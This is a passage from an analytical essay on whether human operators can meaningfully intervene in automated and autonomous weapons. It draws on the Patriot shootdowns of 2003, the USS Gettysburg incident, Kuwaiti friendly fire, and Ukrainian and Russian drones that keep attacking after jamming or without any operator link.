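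In the actual war, US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements, and two of them (18%) destroyed friendly aircraft. That prompted the Army's air defence chief to ask the U.S. Army Research Laboratory to study the operators' performance.

The Defense Science Board also blamed the isolation of individual batteries and poor IFF performance, which the services had already seen in training exercises. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which stated that officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills needed to follow other air traffic had "atrophied". This fits Bainbridge's argument about lost practice, although the quoted passage includes no measurements.

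After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, barred the batteries from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to ask. By luck, no more missiles came, so the restriction did no harm.

### Hawley's conclusions from 35 years with Patriot

Hawley started working on Patriot in the late 1970s. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there is more air traffic and mistaken identification is much more likely. In early studies, Hawley and his colleagues found the software too brittle to handle aircraft automatically, and the Army's first guidance to units was not to use automatic mode.

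In the 1991 Gulf War, ballistic missile engagements were too fast for semi-automatic operation, and Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles persuaded the Army to rely on automatic mode. Hawley says there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army later reduced its crews' experience and training.

Hawley warned of these risks in a 1992 paper. He says that after the 2003 shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened". This is Hawley's own account of praise for his work, and the first version was unpublished, so it deserves some caution. But the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about excessive trust and weak operator control.

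Hawley's main complaint about the design is that operators in automatic mode can stop an engagement but have few opportunities to influence the software's processing before that point. They therefore tend to get involved late, with little understanding of how the software produced its result.

Hawley criticises the Army's training for teaching crews rote drills. Passing these drills qualified them for the duty roster, so the Army tested whether they could follow steps but not whether they could question a track. He argues that an operator who has practised only clear cases cannot handle an ambiguous one, and that the software has the same weakness.

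These two weaknesses make Hawley's "dangerous middle ground" worse. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned the Army laboratory's study, described the operator's job in that middle ground as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley also distrusts official assurances about human control. Patriot operated for years under a requirement for "positive human control". He says nobody clearly defined the term and that it could amount to having a "warm body" at the console. In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

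He would keep automatic operation, because a large missile attack could overwhelm people who insisted on approving each shot, and operators who trust a system too little can also cause failures. He wants crews to learn through experience when the system is reliable, train on difficult cases, and try out new equipment while engineers can still change it.

#### What the Army changed

After 2003, the Army added oversight to engagement decisions, taught trainees how to check the system's identifications, and included incidents like the two shootdowns in training. But Hawley reported in 2017 that mistakes of the same kind still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when operators faced situations they had neither seen nor trained for.

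This is unusually direct evidence about trained weapons crews facing something new, but it would be stronger if Hawley had given the number of tests and mistakes. The Pentagon's director of operational testing, quoted in Armed Forces Journal in 2011, provides some independent support. He found that Patriot had grown so complex that it required more expertise than Army training provided.

Hawley's team and the Army's air defence school ran a demonstration in which expert instructors trained soldiers from an operational unit, using a method designed to build expertise through deliberate practice. Hawley reports positive results, suggesting that better training was possible. Units became able to get extra training equipment, but the Army did not reorganise its courses around the method. It also kept moving people to new posts, although operators needed several years of full-time work just to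 become reasonably proficient.

Hawley's latest findings are nearly ten years old, so they may not describe today's crews. Ding wrote in 2024 that the military had upgraded the software and improved the interfaces since the shootdowns, but he thought it still bought and developed Patriot software in the same basic way. His article does not show how well current Patriot operators handle unscripted events in tests. The Navy made the best-documented recent changes, after a shootdown of its own.

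### The USS Gettysburg

In December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of a US carrier group in the Red Sea. The Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, were attacking ships there with drones and missiles. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A Navy investigation published a year later revealed what went wrong on the night of 21 December (GMT):

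1. For weeks, the ship had been having trouble with its IFF and with Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. Air Force Times reports that the IFF faults had gone largely unaddressed.
2. At around 5 p.m., the group launched strikes against the Houthis. The Gettysburg had not taken part in planning them. Link 16 was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m.
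3. The Houthis responded sooner than expected. Commanders moved some of the strike jets to air defence, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain.
4. A new watch took over in the ship's combat information centre while jets were returning to the carrier. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault.
5. The ship reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. A radar aircraft overhead was having problems too.
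6. Observers on the Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had landed. Two F/A-18s on their way to the carrier appeared as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.
7. Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., the ship fired a missile at each jet. The first jet's two crew members saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

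The crew had also targeted a third F/A-18, but did not fire at it.

The new watch probably misinterpreted the lack of IFF replies from the jets because they thought IFF was working. A missing reply is good reason for suspicion when IFF works, but when it is broken, friendly aircraft also appear not to reply, so a crew can infer almost nothing from a missing reply. Laboratory studies of automation bias mostly concern people who accept a machine's wrong answer, whereas this crew put too much trust in the lack of an answer.

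#### Almost five minutes without a cease-fire order

At 11:25 p.m., the carrier group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track that others had identified as a cruise missile. Somebody then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread that the ship might be firing at friendly jets, but for almost five minutes the battle watch captain, one of the officers on duty, gave no order to cancel the engagement or cease fire. The War Zone adds that people ignored or did not hear calls to stop.

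The delay probably did not cause the loss of the first jet, because that missile was already in the air. The ship fired both missiles within about a minute, so only an almost immediate order could have prevented the second launch. The rest of the delay mattered because the third jet was still at risk. The officers had a clear warning from the victims and the authority to order a stop, but they did not give the order.

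#### Blame and repairs

Navy investigators concluded that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong, given all the information available to him. They found that he had low situation awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. The Navy removed him from command about a month after the shootdown. But investigators thought that people at multiple levels could have prevented it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the contributing factors: too little integrated training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not challenge the decision strongly enough.

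One strike group official complained that joint training had amounted to working through a list. The group had wanted more than two days at sea together so crews could find out what failed and try something else. Hawley made a similar criticism of Patriot drills, although the Navy approached automation very differently.

The Navy found that the IFF software problem also affected other ships. It has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. Published accounts of these changes do not measure whether crews now notice a failed identification system sooner.

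### Army and Navy practice compared

In November 2024, the month before the Gettysburg shootdown, Kahn and colleagues compared how the Army used Patriot and the Navy used Aegis. Both systems can identify threats and fire at them automatically unless a person intervenes, but the two services organised the people working with them very differently.

| | Army with Patriot | Navy with Aegis |
|---|---|---|
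| Automatic identification | A single mode | Separate functions that the crew can switch on one by one |
| Preferred way of fighting | Automatic, according to guidance from 2002 | People make the decisions |
| Identifying a track | Operators largely accept the computer's answer | Several qualified sailors take part, even in an automatic mode |
| Training | Act fast and trust the system | Expect parts of the system to fail |

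The Navy's arrangement addresses several of Hawley's criticisms by giving people more ways to influence the software before a launch and keeping them involved in identifying aircraft. Kahn and colleagues still conclude that neither approach prevents every accident. They cite the Vincennes, and the Gettysburg is now a second example.

A 1991 Navy training manual, which Kahn and colleagues quote, warns that IFF may not be working and advises getting other aircraft to investigate a contact that does not reply. But if time is short, the crew "must assume that the contact is an enemy". The crew therefore learns to doubt the equipment, yet has to act as if it were reliable when they have no time to check. This weakness may help explain why scepticism is not enough. The manual is old and may not have influenced the Gettysburg's crew, but any air defence unit needs some rule for this situation, and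 a rule that favours firing will sometimes kill friendly forces.

The shootdowns cannot show which service's approach is safer, because the available figures are not comparable. Patriot units destroyed two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements in 2003, while the Houthis tried to attack Navy forces in the Red Sea more than 200 times between October 2023 and the Gettysburg shootdown. These figures suggest that Navy crews made such mistakes less often, but an attempted attack is not the same as an engagement, many of the Navy's targets were slow drones, and the number of friendly aircraft nearby was different. A useful comparison would also need to count the friendly aircraft that crews nearly fired at and then recognised, such as the third jet near the Gettysburg, if that is why it survived.

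### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, the third day of a US war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely. People who remembered the friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003 might have suspected an automated missile battery.

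A day later, people familiar with the matter said a Kuwaiti fighter was the more likely cause, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. Air Data News cites reports that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have fired three missiles and hit all three jets. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* adds that the pilot was reportedly responding to Iranian drones.

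If these accounts are right, a pilot made the mistake, and no weapon launched automatically. A former US Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the normal procedure is to query an aircraft's IFF and then, if there is no friendly reply, identify it by sight. He thought an F-15E was hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. It was unclear whether the American jets' IFF was on.

The Kuwaitis were under great pressure, as an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before. Janes reports that three Iranian pilots later claimed on state television that their raid on a US base had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting down the F-15s, but the pilots had an obvious interest in taking credit.

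CENTCOM's statement attributed the loss of the three F-15Es to Kuwaiti air defences and left the cause to an investigation. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação* (Valduga, 2026) reports that Congressional Research Service data also list the jets as friendly-fire losses. By early December 2026, there appeared to be no published official finding that a Kuwaiti pilot fired the missiles, or why. The claim that one did therefore rests on unnamed sources and preliminary assessments.

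Other cases point to human error without an automated launch. In March 2003, an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to his aircraft, though nobody was hurt. On 4 December 2026, another F-16 pilot had to eject near the Strait of Hormuz. Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that CENTCOM's preliminary explanation was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft".

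These cases do not rule out automation as a cause of the 2003 shootdowns. Fighter pilots rely on radar and IFF too, and the F-16 pilot fired at the battery in response to its radar. But people also shoot down aircraft by mistake without automation, so automation cannot explain every such case. To find out whether it makes these mistakes more common, researchers would have to compare similar crews facing similar traffic, which is very hard to do with wartime data.

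### Operators, organisations or software procurement

Operator error, the simplest explanation for a mistaken shootdown, is less plausible if another competent crew with the same training and information would probably have done the same. This applies to the crew that shot down the Tornado, because they followed their rules and acted as the Army had taught them. Operator error is more plausible in the Gettysburg case, where the captain's team had several pieces of evidence that the jets were friendly, although the people on watch did not know that their main identification tool was broken.

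Training and organisation explain more. The Army taught Patriot crews to trust the system and sent a battery into combat without its full communications equipment. The Navy gave the Gettysburg little time to practise with the ships and aircraft it had to protect. These findings are persuasive because the failures existed before anyone fired, but investigators can find organisational weaknesses after almost any accident. To establish that these weaknesses contributed, they would need to show that units without them make fewer mistakes.

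#### Ding's argument about procurement

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, traces accidents to the way the military buys software. Under the waterfall model, officials fix the requirements first, a contractor builds the system, and operators try it near the end. By then, a major change is slow and expensive. Ding argues that this process produces confusing displays, hides problems that operators would have found early, and leaves known faults in place.

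In the 1970s, an engineer with combat experience who worked on Aegis, the combat system later used on the Vincennes, argued for a display that showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, but he lost the argument. A government audit published three weeks after the Vincennes shootdown, but based on interviews done before it, found that Aegis tests were unrealistic. Crews could work out roughly when a test threat would come, from which direction and of what type, so the tests showed little about how they would handle a surprise.

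By 2003, operational testing had shown that the Patriot system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army had neither fixed the problem nor covered it in operators' training. In 1991, a Patriot battery had failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers, because of a timing error that grew the longer its computer ran. Specialists already knew about the error and had written a fix, but did not treat it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long.

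Ding compares these failures with software that the US Air Force used to schedule flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers had worked closely with users from the start, and when the number of flights overloaded the program, the developers fixed it within 12 hours. The case supports his claim that close contact speeds up repairs. However, a scheduling program is much easier to change during use than a missile system, and its users did not have to decide within a minute whether to fire.

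Ding chose his three accidents as typical illustrations of two rival theories, Perrow's theory and high reliability theory, to test his own argument against them. But because all three are accidents, they cannot show how often waterfall projects turn out safely. He doubts that more experienced Patriot crews would have greatly reduced the risk, because they had so little time and information. The British finding on the Tornado weakens that claim, because a crew trained to recognise false alarms might have waited long enough for the computer to correct itself.

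The Gettysburg shootdown is a fairer test of Ding's argument, because the Navy published its findings after his article. The findings partly support him. Software faults affected IFF on many ships, and the Navy spent heavily on correcting Aegis after the shootdown. But procurement does not explain why the new watch was unaware of the fault or why nobody ordered a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

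#### Which changes would have helped

The explanations matter because they lead to different remedies. The table gives a rough judgement of whether each remedy would have prevented the shootdown.

| Remedy | Vincennes | Tornado | F/A-18 | Gettysburg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person must approve each launch | No, people decided | No, the crew decided | Probably | No, the captain decided |
| A clear warning when IFF fails | Unclear | Probably | Unlikely | Probably |
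| Training with false alarms | Possibly | Probably | Possibly | Possibly |
| Operators help design the displays | Probably | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

Requiring approval would have made a clear difference only for the F/A-18, where the director did not intend to fire. In the other cases, a person chose to fire because the available information was wrong or the crew misread it. A warning about failed equipment is a more modest measure, but it would have given two crews a reason to doubt what they saw. In 2004, the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. Twenty years later, the Gettysburg's new watch still relied on someone telling them that the ship's IFF was not working.

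## Reports from Ukraine on drones whose operators lose contact

The air defence crews had working controls but misjudged the situation. In Ukraine, a drone operator can judge correctly and still be unable to act because the enemy has jammed the link to the drone.

Much of the fighting depends on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft whose pilots wear goggles showing the view from an onboard camera. Many carry explosives and fly into their target. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) describes six months on an FPV team in the Donbas region in 2024 and 2025. He left disillusioned, partly because the drones were so easy to jam.

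### Why the link fails near the target

A jammer transmits radio noise that drowns out the pilot's commands. In open air, a signal weakens with the square of the distance, so if the jammer and the pilot's transmitter are equally powerful,

noise / signal at the drone = (distance to pilot / distance to jammer)².

Suppose the pilot is 10 km from a target with a jammer beside it. When the drone is halfway there, the noise and the signal are equally strong. At 500 m from the target, the noise is about 360 times stronger than the signal. Real links can tolerate some noise, for example by switching frequencies, but the noise still grows as the drone approaches. Hills or trees may also block the signal when the drone descends to attack. Jalopnik's *Why Cheap FPV Drones Aren't The Future Of Airpower*, which discusses Jajcay's essay, notes that one big tree can be enough.

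The pilot also gets the first clear view of the target in the last few hundred metres. From 1 km away, a vehicle may be a few dark pixels, and the pilot may have to get much closer to tell an army truck from an ambulance. Jamming therefore tends to cut off control just as the picture becomes good enough to justify changing the plan. The pilot may still receive video for a while, because a jammer beside the target mainly overwhelms the drone's receiver, which isn't used to send video.

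### Four responses to jamming

The simplest response is to replace radio with a thin fibre-optic cable, which the drone unreels and which carries its video and commands. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20%. The pilot can see and steer until impact, so this response preserves the chance to intervene better than any other. But the cable can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range.

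A reliable link also doesn't protect civilians if the pilot means to attack them. On 2 July 2026, a Russian fibre-optic drone hit a petrol station in Kharkiv and injured three people, including a seven-year-old, according to Gwara Media's *Russian fiber-optic FPV drone targets gas station in Kharkiv* (2026).

Relay drones shorten the radio path. DSHR's Blog (2024) describes a large Ukrainian night bomber that can also serve as a "mother-ship" for smaller drones, with a signal repeater and directional antennas. If a relay in the earlier example hovers 2 km from the target, the noise at 500 m is nine times stronger than the signal instead of 360 times. The pilot keeps control for longer but may still lose it at the end. If several drones share a relay, losing it cuts them all off at once.

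Many drones now carry software usually called terminal guidance. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software tracks it and steers the drone towards it. Russia uses similar software. The Public's *Russia attacked Zaporizhzhia, Dnipropetrovsk, Kherson, Mykolaiv and Donetsk regions overnight* (2026) mentions a version of the Geran attack drone that tracks a locked target after losing contact with its operator.

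Terminal guidance software changes how jamming affects everyone near the target. Small attack drones rarely have a useful preset behaviour for a lost link, so jamming a drone without this software usually makes the attack fail, which serves as a crude abort. If the drone has the software, the attack continues after jamming cuts off the pilot.

The last response is software that selects the target itself. People choose an area and the kinds of object to attack, and the drone finds and attacks them. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, head of the Ukrainian developer The Fourth Law, told the BBC that a soldier will eventually only need to press a button in a phone app (*The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*). If the drone has no link to an operator, nobody can intervene after launch.

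Autonomous weapons were not yet in widespread use in November 2026, although analysts had noted Russian use in Ukraine, according to AFP's *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026). KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) describes military AI as mainly human-in-the-loop. But President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to Kakissis's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

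Public accounts do not always distinguish drones that follow a target a person chose from drones that select their own. Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft in one raid used AI to "find and strike" their targets after losing signal, according to a Business Insider headline that the Institute for the Study of War reproduces. That could mean software that finds a target again after a pilot has marked it, or software that picks any aircraft it recognises.

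### One attack with machine guidance

This attack is hypothetical, but its steps match published descriptions of Ukrainian systems. A drone flying at 25 m/s encounters jamming 300 m from its target.

1. The pilot flies the drone to the area by radio and looks for a target. Recognition software may highlight possible ones.
2. At 500 m, the pilot sees what looks like a military truck, marks it and confirms the attack.
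3. The software takes over the steering. Impact is 20 s away.
4. At 300 m, with 12 s left, the jammer blocks the pilot's commands.
5. The drone hits whatever the software is tracking.

The handover distance is realistic for one common module, the TFL-1. Velhan says in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* that it guides an FPV drone over its last 400 to 500 m. The distance can be much longer on other drones. *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system* reports up to 2 km for an interceptor that attacks other aircraft. After pressing an "Intercept" button, the pilot can still control the thrust or detonate the drone from the ground.

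While the link works, a pilot can usually override the guidance. In the example, any command must reach the drone before the 300 m point. If the pilot needs 6 seconds to notice a problem, understand it and act, the first sign of the problem must appear by 450 m, only two seconds after the handover. The pilot may be able to see a problem that first appears in the remaining 18 seconds, but cannot act in time to change the outcome.

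In 18 seconds, somebody walking can cover 27 m, enough to get from a doorway to the truck. The driver may get out with raised hands, or another vehicle may pass in front and the tracker may start following that one instead. Jamming ends the pilot's ability to respond to new problems when the drone is 450 m from the target, rather than 150 m with an unjammed link.

*Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, states that a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and engaging a target. That is true in this example, since the pilot chose the truck and confirmed the attack. But the pilot based that decision on how the scene looked 20 seconds before impact.

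Makers present a longer lock-on range as progress, and it is a military advantage. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that ranges have grown from 300 m to an average of 1 km in combat. At 25 m/s, a drone that locks on at 1 km takes 40 seconds to reach its target, and the scene can change in that time. The pilot also has to judge the target from further away, and can use the extra time to abort only if the link lasts.

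### Hit rates, losses and the spread of machine guidance

The best-known figures come largely from people with something to gain, and good recent figures on losses to jamming are especially hard to find. New America's *The Future of War is Electromagnetic* reports that Russian jamming cost Ukraine hundreds of drones in the Donbas war that began in 2014, before Ukraine was building them by the million.

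| Figure | Who supplied it | Their interest |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20% of attacks succeed without machine guidance, 70–80% with it | Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, in interviews with CSIS | Manufacturers sell the software, and officials want support for it |
| 20–30% of FPV strike missions succeed | Jajcay, as Jalopnik reports | No stated link to a manufacturer, but one person's experience |
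| 10,000 AI-enhanced drones on order in 2024, against nearly 2 million built | Ukrainian procurement, according to CSIS | The government wants to show that it is modernising |
| More than 70 AI systems in use, and a goal of equipping every front-line drone | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine | It promotes the country's drone industry |

The first row roughly matches another claim from the same study, that guided drones need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. At a 75% success rate, a hit takes 1.3 drones on average (1/0.75). Eight or nine drones per hit corresponds to a success rate of 11% or 12%. But both claims may come from the same people, so their agreement is weak confirmation. According to the study, Ukrainian forces also accept a strike within a "reasonable radius", so some successes may be near misses.

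Jajcay's figure suggests a smaller improvement, with the success rate tripling from 25% to 75% rather than increasing fivefold from 15% to 75%. Machine guidance probably helps a great deal, since it solves a problem that pilots complained about. None of these figures measures how often pilots aborted an attack or how often a guided drone hit the wrong thing.

Sellers and users both have reasons to emphasise hits. Ukrainian defence technology companies raised about $129 million in 2025, according to KSE Institute, and the largest investments went to AI and software. *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They're Already Winning*, published by the state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that soldiers who use a TFL-1 drone earn extra points they can exchange for equipment.

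The order for 10,000 drones amounted to about 0.5% of Ukraine's 2024 production. In mid-2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine vision still could not tell targets apart on their own. A year later, Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, described large-scale use of terminal guidance, first on short-range FPV drones in 2025 and then on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. The share is therefore now far above 0.5%, but no reliable current percentage exists. The ministry's figure of 70 systems does not provide one because it counts products, each of which may equip anywhere from a hundred to a hundred thousand drones.

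Crews often can't tell why they lost a drone. The pilot's screen can go blank in the same way whether the drone was jammed, had a broken part or flew behind a hill.

### The trial near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers in Ukraine two years earlier, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The claim came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker.

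Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) gives Kokhanovskyy's account of ten quadcopters that flew to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in an autonomous "Terminator mode". They had no link to an operator and sent no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

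We know only that Kokhanovskyy made the claim. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, as Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out, and officially does not field such weapons. Accounts of his role differ. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* describes the drones as his company's, but PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* reports that his current company was not involved and that he knows the project first-hand.

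The evidence for the deaths is indirect, because a pilot who finds two bodies and a wrecked truck on a heavily contested stretch of front cannot easily tell which weapon hit them, or when. If one drone hit each of these three targets, no one has reported any result from the other seven. That fits poorly with Kokhanovskyy's boast that "we know everything will be dead".

He may also have had a motive to advertise the technology. Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, and other officials at the event where he spoke said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. But he took some risk by admitting to a test that may have broken national policy, so he is less likely to have made the test up entirely.

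If his account is accurate, people used their judgement only before launch, when they chose the area and decided that everyone in it was a legitimate target. Nobody could have called the drones back if a soldier had tried to surrender, and without video nobody could find out afterwards whether one had. An academic who commented on the report inferred from the test that people make such attacks more effective. Either that or the ban might explain why the test was not repeated.

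### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

The second case has much better evidence. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya, a cheap drone that looks like a model aeroplane, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone without an operator. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes the evidence for that finding.

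| Claim | Evidence | Who examined it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody was steering the drone | It had no antenna for an operator's link, and its group of about six sent no radio signals | Ukrainian investigators |
| Drones of this kind carried a computer suited to recognising objects | Reporters photographed an Nvidia Jetson Orin module in each of two wrecks | Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs, The Insider reports |
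| The software chose the final target | A module held terrain images and code listing types of target | Ukrainian experts |

The first claim is well supported, but it does not prove the third. A drone without an antenna could fly to stored coordinates or match its camera view to a picture of one particular building. Distinguishing those possibilities from real target selection requires examining the code, which only Ukrainian experts are known to have done. The wreck of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article. Russia has not acknowledged the attack, according to *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026).

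Ukraine has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as reckless and in tightening controls on foreign chips, but its officials let reporters inspect similar wrecks. No one has offered comparable evidence for the Bakhmut claim. Ukraine is also testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov.

The software's choice of target probably did not cause the deaths directly. According to the Ukrainian experts, people had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station and pick out propane tanks there. It failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators had selected "a target category, not a victim", and that civilians were sheltering close to the explosion.

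A pilot with live video might have seen the building and steered around it, but the drone would then have hit propane tanks at a petrol station, which could have killed as many people or more. Petrol stations were a regular target, and the fuel company Ukrnafta (2026) counted more than 30 of its own destroyed in the first seven months of the year. Four days earlier, the pilot in Kharkiv had a cable that nobody could jam and still hit a petrol station. Without a link, nobody could have called off the Zaporizhzhia strike late in the flight, but there is little reason to think that a Russian operator would have done so.

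This drone did not lose its operator to jamming. Its builders left out the antenna, so there was never a link to lose.

### How operators adapt between missions

Ukrainian operators have adapted very well to new conditions, mostly between flights. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* describes constant jamming, counter-jamming and frequency changes. The National Guard's switch to cable is a larger adaptation of the same kind.

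Operators have also carried out new tactics. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, which no unit had done before. CSIS reports that people steered the machines remotely and that the attack destroyed the positions. However, the operators had a plan, and the published account does not describe how they handled anything that went wrong.

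FPV pilots get far more practice with failure than Reaper crews do. Only 20% to 30% of their missions succeed, so a pilot who flies ten can expect seven or eight to fail, for varied reasons. After a failure, the pilot can try another route or frequency with the next drone. A TFL-1 drone costs only $448, so a unit can afford to experiment. This practice resembles the varied training that helped airline pilots handle a surprise in the simulator, except that FPV pilots get it in combat against an enemy.

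But the drone that first meets a new kind of jamming is usually lost. By the next flight, the crew knows about the jamming, so it is no longer unforeseen. Accounts of quick learning also come mainly from units and companies that did well, since crews that failed to adapt are less likely to be interviewed.

Crews cannot fix some problems themselves. The American company Skydio supplied Ukraine with drones that used fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jamming cut their links and shortened their range. Skydio staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while developing a model that resists jamming.

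Russian forces are learning too. Euromaidan Press' *Jamming no longer works* profiles a Ukrainian electronic warfare commander whose methods are useless against Russian fibre-optic drones. Russian drone schools add new technology to their training faster than formal military institutions do, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. The Australian Army Research Centre sees the ability to design, field, adapt and counter drones quickly as central to success in battle.

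Machine guidance could erode operators' flying skills. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use a guided drone in 30 minutes to a day, whereas they once needed extensive flying practice. The army gains many more operators, but those who have mostly learned to mark targets have little to fall back on when the software fails because of fog or a decoy. If guidance raises the success rate to 75%, pilots also see only two or three failures in ten missions, so the problem of lost practice that Bainbridge described could appear within months.

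Learning by trial and error works well in a war fought with cheap drones because in most failures only the drone is lost. It works much less well when the failure is an attack on the wrong people, and the crew may never find out about the attack if the link was down.

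## What the evidence means for autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

Supporters of autonomous weapons often offer the reassurance that a person can step in. Misled crews, overloaded supervisors and jammed drones all give reasons to doubt it. The doubt amounts to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A power to intervene makes a weapon more acceptable only if somebody can use that power competently.
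2. To use it competently, a person has to notice the problem and understand it, and needs enough time, a working link and controls, and the authority to act.
3. In many engagements, at least one of these conditions is missing.
4. In those engagements, therefore, the power to intervene does not make the weapon more acceptable.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. They are all close to the truth, but each claims a little too much.

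### A power that people rarely manage to use

An operator who stops only three in ten wrong attacks is still better than no operator, if nothing else changes. But an army may use a weapon more freely because somebody is supervising it. Suppose it would use an unsupervised weapon 1,000 times and hit the wrong target in 100 of them. With this operator, 70 wrong attacks would get through. If the army feels reassured and uses the weapon 2,000 times at the same error rate, 140 would get through. There seems to be no published measurement of this effect for weapons, so its size is a guess.

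Some philosophers and campaigners object to autonomous weapons on grounds of human dignity. They think a person should make any decision to kill, because a machine cannot appreciate what a life is worth. This view doesn't depend on people making better decisions than machines, but it supports a rule that somebody must actually decide on each attack, not just hold a veto that they have no time to use.

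The premise therefore holds in a weaker form. The benefit of being able to intervene in a weapon's operation depends on how often people manage to do so in time, and an army that relies on this ability should know roughly how often that is.

### Stopping a weapon without understanding the fault

Not all of the listed conditions are necessary for weapons that are safe when they stop. A person who only wants to stop a weapon has to notice that something is wrong but can diagnose the problem later, as with the falling drones in the DARPA trial.

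In the earlier example of a diving munition, that saves the 8 seconds the operator spent on diagnosis. The response takes 11 seconds instead of 19, and the margin before impact grows from one second to nine.

Stopping a correct attack because something seems wrong may be acceptable when the target is a parked lorry, but in missile defence it can kill the people the weapon protects. The operator of a defensive gun therefore needs to understand what is happening.

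Meeting every condition also doesn't guarantee a good decision, as the Uruzgan strike showed. This strengthens the argument, because some engagements that meet them all will still go wrong.

### How many engagements lack a condition

Nobody has counted the engagements in which an operator could have intervened, so no percentage is available. The claim that operators cannot intervene in many engagements rests instead on whole classes of engagement. Ballistic missile defence leaves them too little time. Jamming cuts the link to many attack drones close to the target, and some drones have no link. When one person supervises dozens of weapons, that person is not watching most of them at the moment of attack. Operators have more opportunity to intervene with drones that watch a target for hours and with fibre-optic drones, which pilots can steer until impact.

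The premise is easier to test for a particular weapon. Before anyone fires, engineers can work out how much time an operator would have and how well the communications link is likely to work. Establishing whether the operator would notice and understand a problem is harder, and requires trials with failures that the operator does not expect.

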